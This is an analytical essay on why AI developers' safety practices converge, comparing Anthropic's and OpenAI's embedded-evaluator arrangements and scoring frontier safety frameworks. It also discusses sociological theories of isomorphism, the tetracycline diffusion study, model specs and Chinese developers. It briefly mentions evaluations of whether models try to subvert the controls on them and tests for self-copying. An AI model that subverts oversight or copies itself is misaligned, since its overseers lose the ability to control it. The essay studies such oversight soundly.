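In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, and called on governments to require the same of its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise the same weekend, on 12 September. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving this access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire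 (a company that analyses the internal workings of models).

The two arrangements differ most in access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given the six METR staff company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, adds that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

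OpenAI instead decides access task by task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, under scoped rules, to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this is not comparable to employee-like access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for embedded evaluation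 exist yet.

Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of METR's reports. Transluce has editorial control of its report on OpenAI but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the point or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so.

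The companies' powers to redact also differ. Under the October terms, as Сизов reports them, Anthropic can remove only information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In both arrangements, the assessors can tell readers about the effect of redactions.

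Anthropic has not always been as open as its October terms. METR staff had been working there since 12 August on a separate question, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people and some fifteen interviews. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from that assessment. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but readers could not check much of the reasoning behind it.

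OpenAI's version kept the presence of outsiders on site, access to unreleased models, public reports and the right to disclose the effect of redactions. It dropped employee-level general access and the short list of things the company may redact. Its additions are that the four assessors have different specialities and that Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and publish a record of the access requests OpenAI refused. A third developer could sensibly take parts from both versions.

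Mowshowitz describes Altman's September promise as a response to Anthropic's, and the timing makes that likely. OpenAI's programme looks less like a copy. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's promise. OpenAI also says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. METR may be a common source too. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. I think Anthropic's pledge influenced the timing and wording of OpenAI's promise, while OpenAI's existing relationships and its caution shaped what it delivered.

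This is a partial success for the race to the top. OpenAI gave outsiders more access than before, and as Mowshowitz notes, nobody was forcing it to. But it did not match Anthropic's terms, and Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers it had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise".

Embedded assessors could matter more than other copied practices because they make the rest of a developer's safety work visible. The developer that put off guarding its model against theft did so because outsiders saw too little of the work to repay its cost of 8 units. If an assessor's report showed them nine tenths of the work, and acceptance was still worth 10 units, the work would earn 9 and the developer would do it with no change in motive. Redactions in the report would reduce that return.

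### What to expect if this view is right

A developer that copies in order to learn should keep improving its version after adopting it, because it keeps seeing what rivals do and what its own tests miss. Frequent revisions alone don't show this, since they can remove commitments as well as add them. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, using broader access. If this view is right, OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors should by then have moved toward Anthropic's. In an early sign against the view, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding.

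If copying spreads practices that work, late adopters should also catch up. Suppose the best version of a practice scores 80 out of 100 for strength, a late adopter starts at 40, and each revision closes half the remaining gap. Its score then rises to 60, 70 and 75. A late adopter that wants only acceptance should instead rise to the lowest score outsiders will accept, perhaps 50, and stay there. Both explanations predict improvement at the first revision and differ about whether it continues at the second or third, so a single comparison soon after adoption cannot distinguish them.

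The last prediction is that developers drop weak versions of a practice soon after somebody exposes them, without waiting for their rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI both moved quickly, promising deeper outside access within about two months of the Hugging Face incident. But according to NPR, Altman made his promise when worry about catastrophic risk had captured public attention, so a company seeking only approval would also have had reason to hurry.

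### When the weaker version spreads

The same processes that spread good practices among developers can also spread bad ones. A developer that learns it can do less on safety and still satisfy recruits and governments will do less, and companies that were doing more may start to question the extra effort. Developers have already weakened some of their published commitments.

Suppose three developers' versions of a practice score 80, 60 and 40. If each developer closes half its distance to the best version at every revision, the scores become 80, 70 and 60, then 80, 75 and 70. If each closes half its distance to the average, they become 70, 60 and 50, then 65, 60 and 55. In both cases the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrinks from 40 to 20 to 10. DiMaggio and Powell's suggested test, whether variation in a field narrows, would therefore give the same result for a field that was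 improving and for one whose best developer was getting worse, so one has to look at the scores themselves. Haunschild and Miner found that uncertainty strengthens the copying of common practices, which makes convergence on the average a serious possibility in AI safety.

Defenders of the race to the top can reply that recruits and journalists compare developers with the best developer rather than the average one. The reaction to OpenAI's programme somewhat supports this reply. Within two days of the announcement, NPR had compared the programme's terms with Altman's promise and found researchers willing to explain the difference. They could do this because Apollo and Transluce had published the conditions they were working under, which a developer could have forbidden them to do.

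Amodei accepts that commercial pressure toward a race to the bottom is "very real", and the November essay proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators, rather than relying on imitation alone. A law could set a minimum standard that copying could not weaken. Until there is one, the next developer to invite assessors in can choose between Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's, which are less burdensome and are also called embedded assessment.

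## The view that developers are alike because their problems are alike

Unlike the first two explanations, the third does not assume that developers pay attention to one another. Max Weber described people on a street who all put up their umbrellas when a shower begins, each reacting to the rain rather than to the others. On this view, AI developers run similar tests and publish similar policies because they have the same problem, and they would do so even if none of them had heard of the others.

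### One problem and few sensible answers

Developers build their models in much the same way. They train a large neural network to predict text, train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and then sell access to largely the same businesses, programmers and private users. Nobody can tell from the design alone what the finished model will be able to do, so its developer has to test it. A thief could copy the model's files, and customers can use the model in ways its developer never intended.

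The main parts that METR found in the companies' frameworks follow almost directly from these facts. Developers need testing because models' abilities are unpredictable, security because a thief could copy the files, and safeguards on release because some customers have bad intentions. Somebody also has to be responsible for the decisions. Even capability thresholds are unsurprising, since a developer that tests for a dangerous ability must decide what result would change its plans. A team that had never seen Anthropic's policy could plausibly have arrived at the same outline.

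Risk managers in other industries had arrived at something close to it long before. *Approaching Emergent Risks* reports that writers on the subject agree on four basic activities, which are identifying, assessing, responding to and monitoring risks. The study draws on interviews with practitioners at nine British financial organizations. It argues that its findings should be useful in other industries because AI applications, and therefore the work of managing their risks, are consistent across industries. This explanation rests on the same assumption, which the study does not test. Shared textbooks also complicate the explanation, because two companies that follow the same one have not worked independently, even though neither has copied the other.

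The explanation gets weaker as the resemblance gets more detailed. A developer has to draw a line somewhere between ordinary and catastrophic harm, but nothing about its models determines the numbers of deaths and dollars that Anthropic chose in 2023. Anthropic has also acknowledged ARC Evals' influence, so the documents were not invented entirely independently. Similar problems might still explain why so many companies found the borrowed outline suitable.

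### Whether markets select for safety

Similarity that arises because developers face similar problems would be competitive isomorphism, which Hannan and Freeman explained by the failure of worse-suited organizations. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), they proposed a theory of selection as an alternative to the prevailing view that organizations adapt to their surroundings. Haveman and David (2008), in *Ecologists and Institutionalists*, list the theory's reasons for doubting that organizations adapt easily. Organizations have already spent money on equipment and specialized staff, their leaders work with limited information, insiders defend their positions, and people use past decisions to justify similar ones. Legal barriers and the risk of losing legitimacy also discourage change. In this theory, an industry therefore changes largely because some organizations fail and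 different ones replace them.

This explanation fits AI developers badly. They change their safety policies quickly, as Anthropic's repeated revisions show, and none has yet gone out of business because it caused a catastrophe.

Even over a longer period, failure would do little to separate careful developers from careless ones. Suppose a developer has a 5 percent chance each year of failing for commercial reasons, and a further 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys it. A practice that halves the risk of catastrophe lowers the total from 6 percent to 5.5. After three years, about 83 in 100 developers without the practice would still be in business, against 84 in 100 with it. If the practice also delayed products enough to raise the commercial risk from 5 percent to 6, only 82 in 100 developers using it would survive, and developers without it would have the advantage.

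Customers respond much more strongly to failures that hurt them than to failures that hurt others. A bank will soon drop a model that gives one client's account details to another, so competition should make developers alike in how they prevent everyday failures. Frontier safety frameworks address catastrophes, which would mostly harm people who never bought the product. If the frameworks are alike because developers face similar problems, managers and safety staff at different companies must have reached the same precautions by reasoning, with little market pressure.

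Markets may also reward something other than safety. Haveman and David explain that, in Hannan and Freeman's theory, the pressures on organizations favour those that perform reliably and can account rationally for what they do. A published safety framework is such an account, and a developer without one might lose a government contract to a rival that was no safer. Competition would then spread these frameworks, but only because buyers had come to expect them, which is very close to what DiMaggio and Powell meant by institutional isomorphism.

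### The trouble with measuring copying

Researchers could settle much of this if they had a good way to detect copying. Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein (1999), in *The Social Construction of Organizational Knowledge*, read 160 articles that cited DiMaggio and Powell's 1983 paper and found that most had not tried to detect copying. Only 26 tested the theory. Twenty of those tested just one of its three pressures, and 12 of the 20 tested only copying.

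Mizruchi and Fein complained that researchers measured the outcome and assumed the process. For example, a researcher might find that organizations become more likely to adopt a practice as more of their peers adopt it, and report that they imitate each other. But the researcher has observed adoption and has not observed any organization deciding to copy another. The same pattern would appear if a government pressured the whole industry, or if the managers had all taken the same course.

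The complaint that coercive, mimetic and normative pressures are hard to tell apart applies equally to separating them from the effect of similar problems, because AI developers' models have grown more capable over the same years in which the number of safety frameworks has risen.

### The doctors and the new drug

Sociologists learned how much this matters from a study that many of them had taken as proof of copying. In *Medical Innovation* (1966), James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel followed 125 general practitioners in four small Illinois cities as they began to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic that went on sale in November 1953. Interviewers asked doctors which colleagues they discussed medicine with and which they turned to for advice, and prescription records showed when each general practitioner first prescribed the drug. The study became a standard example of a new practice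 spreading through personal contact.

Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, first asked whether the doctors needed to consult each other. Three similar antibiotics were already on the market, and tetracycline had fewer side effects at the same price. A doctor could soon see whether it had worked. Lederle, the first company to sell it, planned to send every physician in the United States 105 mailings in the first year, along with visits from salesmen and heavy advertising in journals. When doctors said what had first influenced them, 57 percent named salesmen and 7 percent named colleagues. When they named the strongest influence, 38 percent chose salesmen and 20 percent chose colleagues.

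The original study left marketing out of its analysis, although it had started as a study of advertising for the drug company Pfizer. Coleman later recalled that he never saw the four communities it covered.

Van den Bulte and Lilien then reanalysed the data for 121 of the doctors, 105 of whom had adopted the drug by the end of the 17 months studied. They estimated the chance that a doctor who had not yet prescribed tetracycline would start in a given month, taking into account the doctor's age, reading, position and attitude to science, and how many of the colleagues who mattered to that doctor had already adopted. They defined those colleagues either as the doctor's own contacts or as doctors with a similar set of relationships, whom the doctor might see as rivals for status. For each definition they used one measure of their own and one that Ronald Burt had built for an earlier reanalysis.

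They ran the model with and without a measure of marketing. They based this measure on the number of advertising pages in three medical journals and assumed that the effect of advertising fell by a quarter each month. The table converts their coefficients into odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means that doctors with the greatest possible exposure to colleagues who had adopted were themselves at twice the odds of adopting, compared with doctors who had no exposure. A ratio of 1 means that colleagues made no difference.

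| Whose adoption counted | Odds without marketing in the model | Odds with marketing in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contacts (Van den Bulte and Lilien's measure) | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Direct contacts (Burt's measure) | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Doctors in a similar position (Van den Bulte and Lilien's measure) | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Doctors in a similar position (Burt's measure) | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Without marketing in the model, doctors seemed to copy each other on all four measures, although the evidence for the lowest figure was weak. With marketing included, none of the four differed reliably from 1. Lederle's advertising predicted adoption in every version, and a model with marketing but no influence from colleagues fitted the data about as well.

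The result is less decisive than it looks. The advertising measure has the same value for every doctor in a given month, so it can show only that doctors adopted faster as the advertising built up. Its correlations with the measures of colleagues' adoption were also between 0.68 and 0.80, and statistical models have trouble separating the effects of such closely related quantities. Van den Bulte and Lilien acknowledged that their model might have missed a real but weaker influence, such as colleagues persuading a doctor who had already heard of the drug from a salesman. A later reanalysis of the same data, which allowed a separate underlying adoption rate for each city in each month, concluded that a doctor's network did matter and that the marketing finding was misleading.

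Studies of other drugs have found copying even after allowing for marketing. Van den Bulte co-wrote one of them, Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2011), *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, which found that the strength of the effect depended on whether the doctor being influenced considered themselves an opinion leader, and on how much of the drug the influencing colleague prescribed. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a study of physicians in Manhattan, estimated that copying added about 11 percent to the effect of marketing. Even on tetracycline, Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, concluded only that copying was not the dominant factor.

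Van den Bulte and Lilien argued that doctors had little reason to rely on colleagues because everything they heard about tetracycline was consistent. AI developers don't have such clear evidence about which safety practices work, so they are more likely to copy one another. The same method still applies to them, though: identify what might have influenced everyone at once, then measure it. For the frameworks, the candidates include rising model capability, the Seoul summit, and ARC Evals, which promoted the idea to the whole industry much as Lederle's salesmen promoted Achromycin, its brand of tetracycline.

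### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared sensible practices. If one developer copied a feature from another, it will have that feature. If it worked alone, it will have the feature with some probability q, so finding the feature in both multiplies the odds of copying by 1/q. Suppose 80 percent of competent developers would include a test for help with biological weapons. Finding that test at two companies multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.25. But if each company working alone had a 5 percent chance of making a certain error in how it scored the test, finding the error at both would multiply the odds by 20. Shared unusual wording is strong evidence for the same reason. Both companies might have taken the error from a third party, such as a shared contractor or a published template, but then they still did not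 reach it independently.

Similar problems also make it hard to explain why a company would adopt a precaution against a danger it does not face. Fennell's hospitals added services that their patients did not need, and a developer would be doing the equivalent if it published detailed thresholds for abilities its models are years from having. However, a developer might reasonably prepare early, and a company that signed the Seoul commitments had promised a framework whatever its models could do. A precaution that makes no sense for the adopter would be better evidence. For example, a developer that lets anyone download its model cannot cut off a user who misuses it, so a promise to do so would suggest that somebody had copied another company's policy without thinking.

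The timing of adoption also helps distinguish between explanations. If a company takes up a practice soon after hiring someone who ran it at a rival, the new employee probably brought it, unless the company made the hire because it had already decided to adopt the practice. If several companies adopt a practice soon after a law takes effect, and companies outside the law's reach do not, the law is the likely cause. If each developer adopts a practice when its own models reach a certain ability, whatever the others are doing, similar problems are the best explanation.

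The promises about embedded assessors can be read as evidence for or against this view. The Hugging Face incident gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same reason to want outsiders closer to their models. That may explain much of what they promised, but not why both promised it on the same weekend.

### Likeness should follow capability

If developers are alike because their problems are alike, two developers whose models have similar abilities should have similar safety practices, whether or not the companies have ties. One could test this by fitting L = c − g × G + t × T, where L is how alike two developers' practices are, G is the gap in capability between their models, T is the strength of their ties, such as shared staff or investors, and c, g and t are estimated from the data. On this view, g should be clearly above zero and t close to zero. If developers copy each other through their ties,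 t should be above zero even among pairs with equally capable models.

This view also predicts differences between developers. Haveman and David describe a pattern researchers have found among newspapers, breweries and car makers, in which large generalists crowd into the centre of a market and leave its edges to specialists. If AI follows this pattern, developers selling general assistants to everyone should have similar practices, while one that builds models mainly for drug research should test more for biological dangers and worry less about risks such as election propaganda. Identical policies at both kinds of developer would count against the view.

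Estimating g and t would be difficult. Twelve developers make 66 pairs, but each developer appears in 11 of them, so the pairs are far from independent observations. Capability and ties also tend to be correlated, because the companies with the strongest models hire from one another and attend the same meetings. Van den Bulte and Lilien had the same problem separating the effect of advertising from that of colleagues. The most informative companies would be those close to another developer in capability but not in ties, or the reverse. Examples would be a Chinese developer whose models nearly match Anthropic's but which shares no staff or investors with it, and a small start-up with much weaker models that former Anthropic employees founded. If similar problems explain the likeness, the Chinese developer's safety practices should resemble Anthropic's more closely than the start-up's do.

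## How alike developers' safety practices have become

Testing the three explanations requires a measure of how alike developers are, and researchers have come closest to one for frontier safety frameworks. They have dated the documents, listed their parts and scored their contents. The frameworks look much more alike in the parts they include than in how their contents score.

### From one framework to twelve

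*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version of the frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs first. Naver and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, followed within seven weeks of Google DeepMind. No other company published one for the next seven months. Then seven did between 3 and 17 February 2025, bringing the total to twelve. METR counted twelve in March and December 2025, and Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026.

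The table's dates and version counts come from Zhu's collection. The third column is a tally from METR's December 2025 comparison, which checked each framework for nine common elements.

| Developer | First framework | METR's elements present, out of 9 | Versions by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 9 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 9 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 9 | 4 |
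| Naver | 17 June 2024 | 5 | 2 |
| Magic | 2 July 2024 | 7 | 1 |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 9 | 2 |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | 9 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | 9 | 2 |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | 8 | 1 |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | 6 | 5 |
| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | 4 | 1 |
| NVIDIA | 17 February 2025 | 5 | 1 |

These dates don't fit a practice that spreads by contact. For the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, the adoption rate under the contact model would be 0.19k once five had a framework and 0.24k once twelve did, just below the peak of 0.25k. Instead, adoption stopped at both points, first for seven months and then for at least eighteen. A deadline explains the timing better, since the signatories had promised to publish by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The seven companies that published that month could hardly have copied each other's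 finished texts, though they had five earlier frameworks to work from.

Eight signatories are missing from the table. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published no such policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute. The other two are IBM, which had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework is about AI that runs on devices.

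### A shared outline

METR checked twelve frameworks for nine elements: capability thresholds, protection of the model's weights against theft, safeguards on release, conditions for halting release, conditions for halting development, tests that draw out a model's full abilities, a timetable for testing, accountability, and a plan for updating the policy. It found 89 of a possible 108 elements, or 82 percent. The first three adopters' frameworks each contained all nine elements, while the nine later ones contained 62 of a possible 81, or 77 percent.

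The first three companies' perfect score means little, because the present list grew out of METR's original August 2024 report, which described what their three policies had in common. Later companies get no credit for anything those three left out, such as Cohere's attention to illegal discrimination. The 77 percent is more informative because it measures how closely the later frameworks follow the outline of the first three. They follow it fairly closely for a group that includes a chip maker, an online retailer and a South Korean internet company.

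All twelve companies included safeguards on release, accountability and a plan for updates. Of the nine later adopters, only four committed to tests that draw out a model's full abilities, and five set conditions for halting development. Both commitments would be expensive to keep, which supports the prediction that the easy parts of a practice spread first. Security for model weights looks like an exception, because it is expensive and eight of the nine promised it. But METR counted promises, and a company can make this one without spending much until it has to keep it.

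The frameworks also cover much the same dangers. In METR's comparison, all but Cohere's cover chemical or biological weapons, and all but Naver's cover cyberattacks or malware. They agree less on automated AI research, meaning models that could speed up the development of more powerful ones. The first three adopters all include it, but of the nine later ones, only Magic, Microsoft and Amazon do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers also differ in how large a safety margin they leave between a test result and the threshold, and in whether they would delete a dangerous model's weights or only pause its development.

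Shared wording would be better evidence of copying than shared topics. OpenAI, Microsoft, Magic and Meta all use some version of the same biological thresholds, which ask whether a model could help a person with little training make a known weapon, or help an expert make a new one. Competent teams could easily arrive at these separately, because they rank dangers by how many people could cause them and how bad they would be. A smaller resemblance is more suggestive of copying. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as its example of a basic technical background, and Microsoft describes a medium-skilled person in nearly the same words. Elsewhere the companies plainly did their own thinking. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI.

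Future frameworks may be more alike than these. In August 2025 METR released its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) into the public domain, so anybody can reuse the text. METR based this template mainly on the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and partly on its own list of common elements, which describes what the first companies did. The draft came out six months after the twelfth framework, so it cannot explain why the first versions were alike.

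### Scores for the content

The frameworks do much worse when judged on how much each part commits the company to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk management organization, scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies and analyses risks, decides which are acceptable and reduces them, and who oversees those decisions. For each of the 780 scores, they published supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

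Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. If there were only two criteria, and one company scored 80 and 0 while another scored 0 and 40, the companies would average 40 and 20, but the peer ceiling would be 60. For the twelve companies, the peer ceiling was 54 percent, three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic's score.

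As of 2025, a developer could have raised its score a great deal by adopting commitments its rivals had published, but none had come close to doing so. This fits poorly with the view that copying spreads practices that work. The gap was widest in risk governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where borrowing should be easiest because other industries offer precedents. By borrowing from its rivals, a developer could have scored up to 75 percent there, but the median was 20 percent. In risk analysis, the ceiling was 39 percent and the median 17, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers may need practices nobody has finished working out.

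The two measures can differ widely. METR found accountability in all twelve frameworks, but only Anthropic described in detail anything like an executive responsible for risk. Three companies mentioned a related role, and the other eight scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. METR also found capability thresholds in nine frameworks, but no company reached 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. Their thresholds often rely on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Many companies also say only that they "may consider" significant steps such as a pause, and leave it unclear who decides.

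The frameworks share headings far more than firm commitments, as one would expect if developers were copying what outsiders can check at a glance. They also have similar omissions. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers nobody has yet listed, but this is difficult, so most teams working alone would probably have left it out too. Difficulty is a less likely reason for omitting internal audit, which large companies commonly have already. But a company that wanted to keep its options open would also leave audit out, whatever its rivals did.

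Stelling and colleagues warn that the documents they scored may not reflect what companies do, that they scored the presence of commitments and not their quality, and that scoring takes judgement. They also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The benchmark came from earlier work by SaferAI itself, and SaferAI's founder, Campos (2025), says in *The EU Code of Practice* that the organization co-wrote one of the frameworks it scored, G42's. The scores are also getting old, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI had all published newer versions of their frameworks by September 2026.

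### Whether late adopters have thinner frameworks

If late adopters mainly want the benefits of having a framework, their frameworks should contain less than earlier ones, and at first sight they do. The first three frameworks published contain every element on METR's list, and the other nine contain about seven each. SaferAI gave its highest score to the first company to publish and its lowest to the eleventh.

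Within the later group, however, the pattern disappears. Naver and Magic, which published in the summer of 2024, average six elements. The seven companies that published in February 2025 average 7.1, and three of them have all nine. Since the list favours the first three companies by construction, most of the apparent effect of lateness comes from comparing later companies with those three.

Differences in model capability, rather than adoption date, could explain why the frameworks differ. Many later adopters, including Cohere, Naver and G42, train models that are much weaker than Anthropic's or OpenAI's and so need less protection. METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasize risks in particular settings rather than focusing only on catastrophes, which may suit what they sell. But G42's framework has all nine elements and xAI's has six, although xAI's models are far more capable. SaferAI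 co-wrote G42's framework, so expert help may have shaped its outline more than the date or the strength of G42's models did. DiMaggio and Powell would count such help as normative pressure. This is a single case, but one for which there is an account of how the framework was written.

The other prediction was that late adopters who copy to learn will keep revising, while those who only want acceptance will stop. By September 2026, five of the nine later adopters (Magic, G42, Amazon, Cohere and NVIDIA) had published only one version, whereas all three early adopters had revised theirs. That favours the acceptance view, although companies with weaker models also have less to revise. Meta, by contrast, published a second version in April 2026 with 57 commitments that Zhu could not trace to the first, more than in any other revision Zhu examined.

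Grades from outside reviewers offer a way to see whether the frameworks are converging over time, the test DiMaggio and Powell proposed. Twice a year the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of experts grade AI companies on subjects that include their safety frameworks. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C+ for their frameworks, and xAI and Meta each a D+. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

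On the institute's numerical scale, where a C is 2.0 and a B- is 2.7, the average for the five companies rose only from 1.90 to 1.94. The gap between the highest and lowest grades grew from 1.0 to 1.7. One late adopter was catching up while the other was falling behind. Five companies over seven months is a small sample, and the reviewers choose their own weights, so some of the change in grades may come from the reviewers rather than the companies. Still, these grades provide no evidence that the substance of frameworks is converging.

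### Documents on how models should behave

Frameworks cover what a developer does when a model becomes dangerous. Some developers also publish a document on how the model should act. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, ranks instructions by who gives them, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of the businesses that build on its models, then users' requests. Anthropic's new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains the reasons for good behaviour and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct followed in September 2026.

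The three developers agree on the main point, that human authority should limit what a model does on its own judgement. Anthropic tells Claude to put safety first when aims conflict, and by safety it chiefly means not undermining proper human oversight. Microsoft ranks human control above finishing the task, and would rather a model fail than circumvent a rule. OpenAI ranks instructions so that businesses and users cannot override the company's rules. Their methods differ, with Anthropic relying on explanation, OpenAI on an order of precedence, and Microsoft on stricter limits. The documents also differ in status, since Anthropic uses its constitution in training and Microsoft had not yet used its draft.

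The three documents reach similar conclusions but are otherwise dissimilar. This is nearly the reverse of what happened with frameworks, where companies adopted the same outline and left much of the content vague. We would expect this pattern if developers had thought about the same problem with less help from a template. But three documents are too few to establish that, and the conclusions may be similar because people at each company can read the other two documents.

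Developers also have outside reasons to publish such a document. Alan Chan of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, noted in a March 2026 policy brief that the EU's Code of Practice commits its signatories to describing how they intend their models to behave. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on whether they disclose such documents, and praised Anthropic for publishing them. More developers will probably follow for these reasons alone, and their documents may resemble one another more than the first three do.

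### Chinese developers

China offers the best natural comparison, because its leading developers build similar models under a different government. None of them is among the twelve, which suggests that similar problems are not enough to produce similar practices. Capability does not explain who publishes a framework either. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had no published framework, although all three build more capable models than several companies that do have one, such as Cohere and Naver.

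Signing the Seoul commitments doesn't explain it either. The Chinese companies Zhipu (now called Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI all signed, and all three are on METR's list of signatories without a framework. The other three on that list are Mistral, which is French, the Technology Innovation Institute, which is in the United Arab Emirates, and Inflection AI, which is American, so failing to publish isn't peculiar to China.

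Chinese developers have had to meet different rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes a regulation, in force since August 2023, that makes companies register public-facing models that could sway public opinion and pass a security assessment before release. Among other things, a company has to show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and respects people's rights. A national standard from April 2025 lists 31 categories of risk to test for. Zhang and colleagues observe that these rules mainly address content and security, not catastrophes. Chinese developers that comply will therefore have worked on different dangers from those in Anthropic's framework.

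Chinese companies resemble one another in ways that METR's list would not show. In December 2024 seventeen of them, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed a set of safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them throughout their life and fix the problems they found. Five more signatories joined an updated version in July 2025, which added a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields. In DiMaggio and Powell's terms, these companies may belong to an organizational field of their own, with its own regulator and its own norms of responsible conduct.

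The two fields overlap. Also in July 2025, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework for developers to take as a model. It covers biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, with "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can restrict further development or release. This is close to METR's outline. Zhang and colleagues describe other jurisdictions as "independently reaching similar conclusions" to China's, but they are not fully independent, since the Shanghai framework recommends LAB-Bench, a biology test that Anthropic also uses. Published tests evidently spread between countries even when staff and investors seldom move between them.

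Comparing published documents may also understate how similar developers' practices are. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek has tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks but has not published the results. If the report is right, DeepSeek does some of the safety work without publishing a framework, which is the opposite of decoupling, and an outsider who compared only frameworks would have counted it as doing nothing. A company seeking acceptance from Western customers and researchers would have had good reason to publicize those tests, so DeepSeek's silence suggests that it ran them for its own purposes or for its government.

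## Staff who move between developers

Staff often move between American developers but seldom between American and Chinese ones. DiMaggio and Powell expected such moves to spread methods between rivals. They also expected similar hiring and promotion to make professionals nearly interchangeable. Developers could then grow alike without adopting practices from one another, because their managers would have arrived with the same ideas.

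### How many people move, and where

Hiring of AI workers has become more concentrated in a small share of firms. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to trace moves between firms from 2010 to 2022. The 10 percent of firms that hired the most AI workers received 56 percent of those who moved in 2010 and 73 percent in 2022. But the study counts anyone whose job description contains AI terms as an AI worker, including staff at banks and retailers, and its data end before the first frontier safety framework was published.

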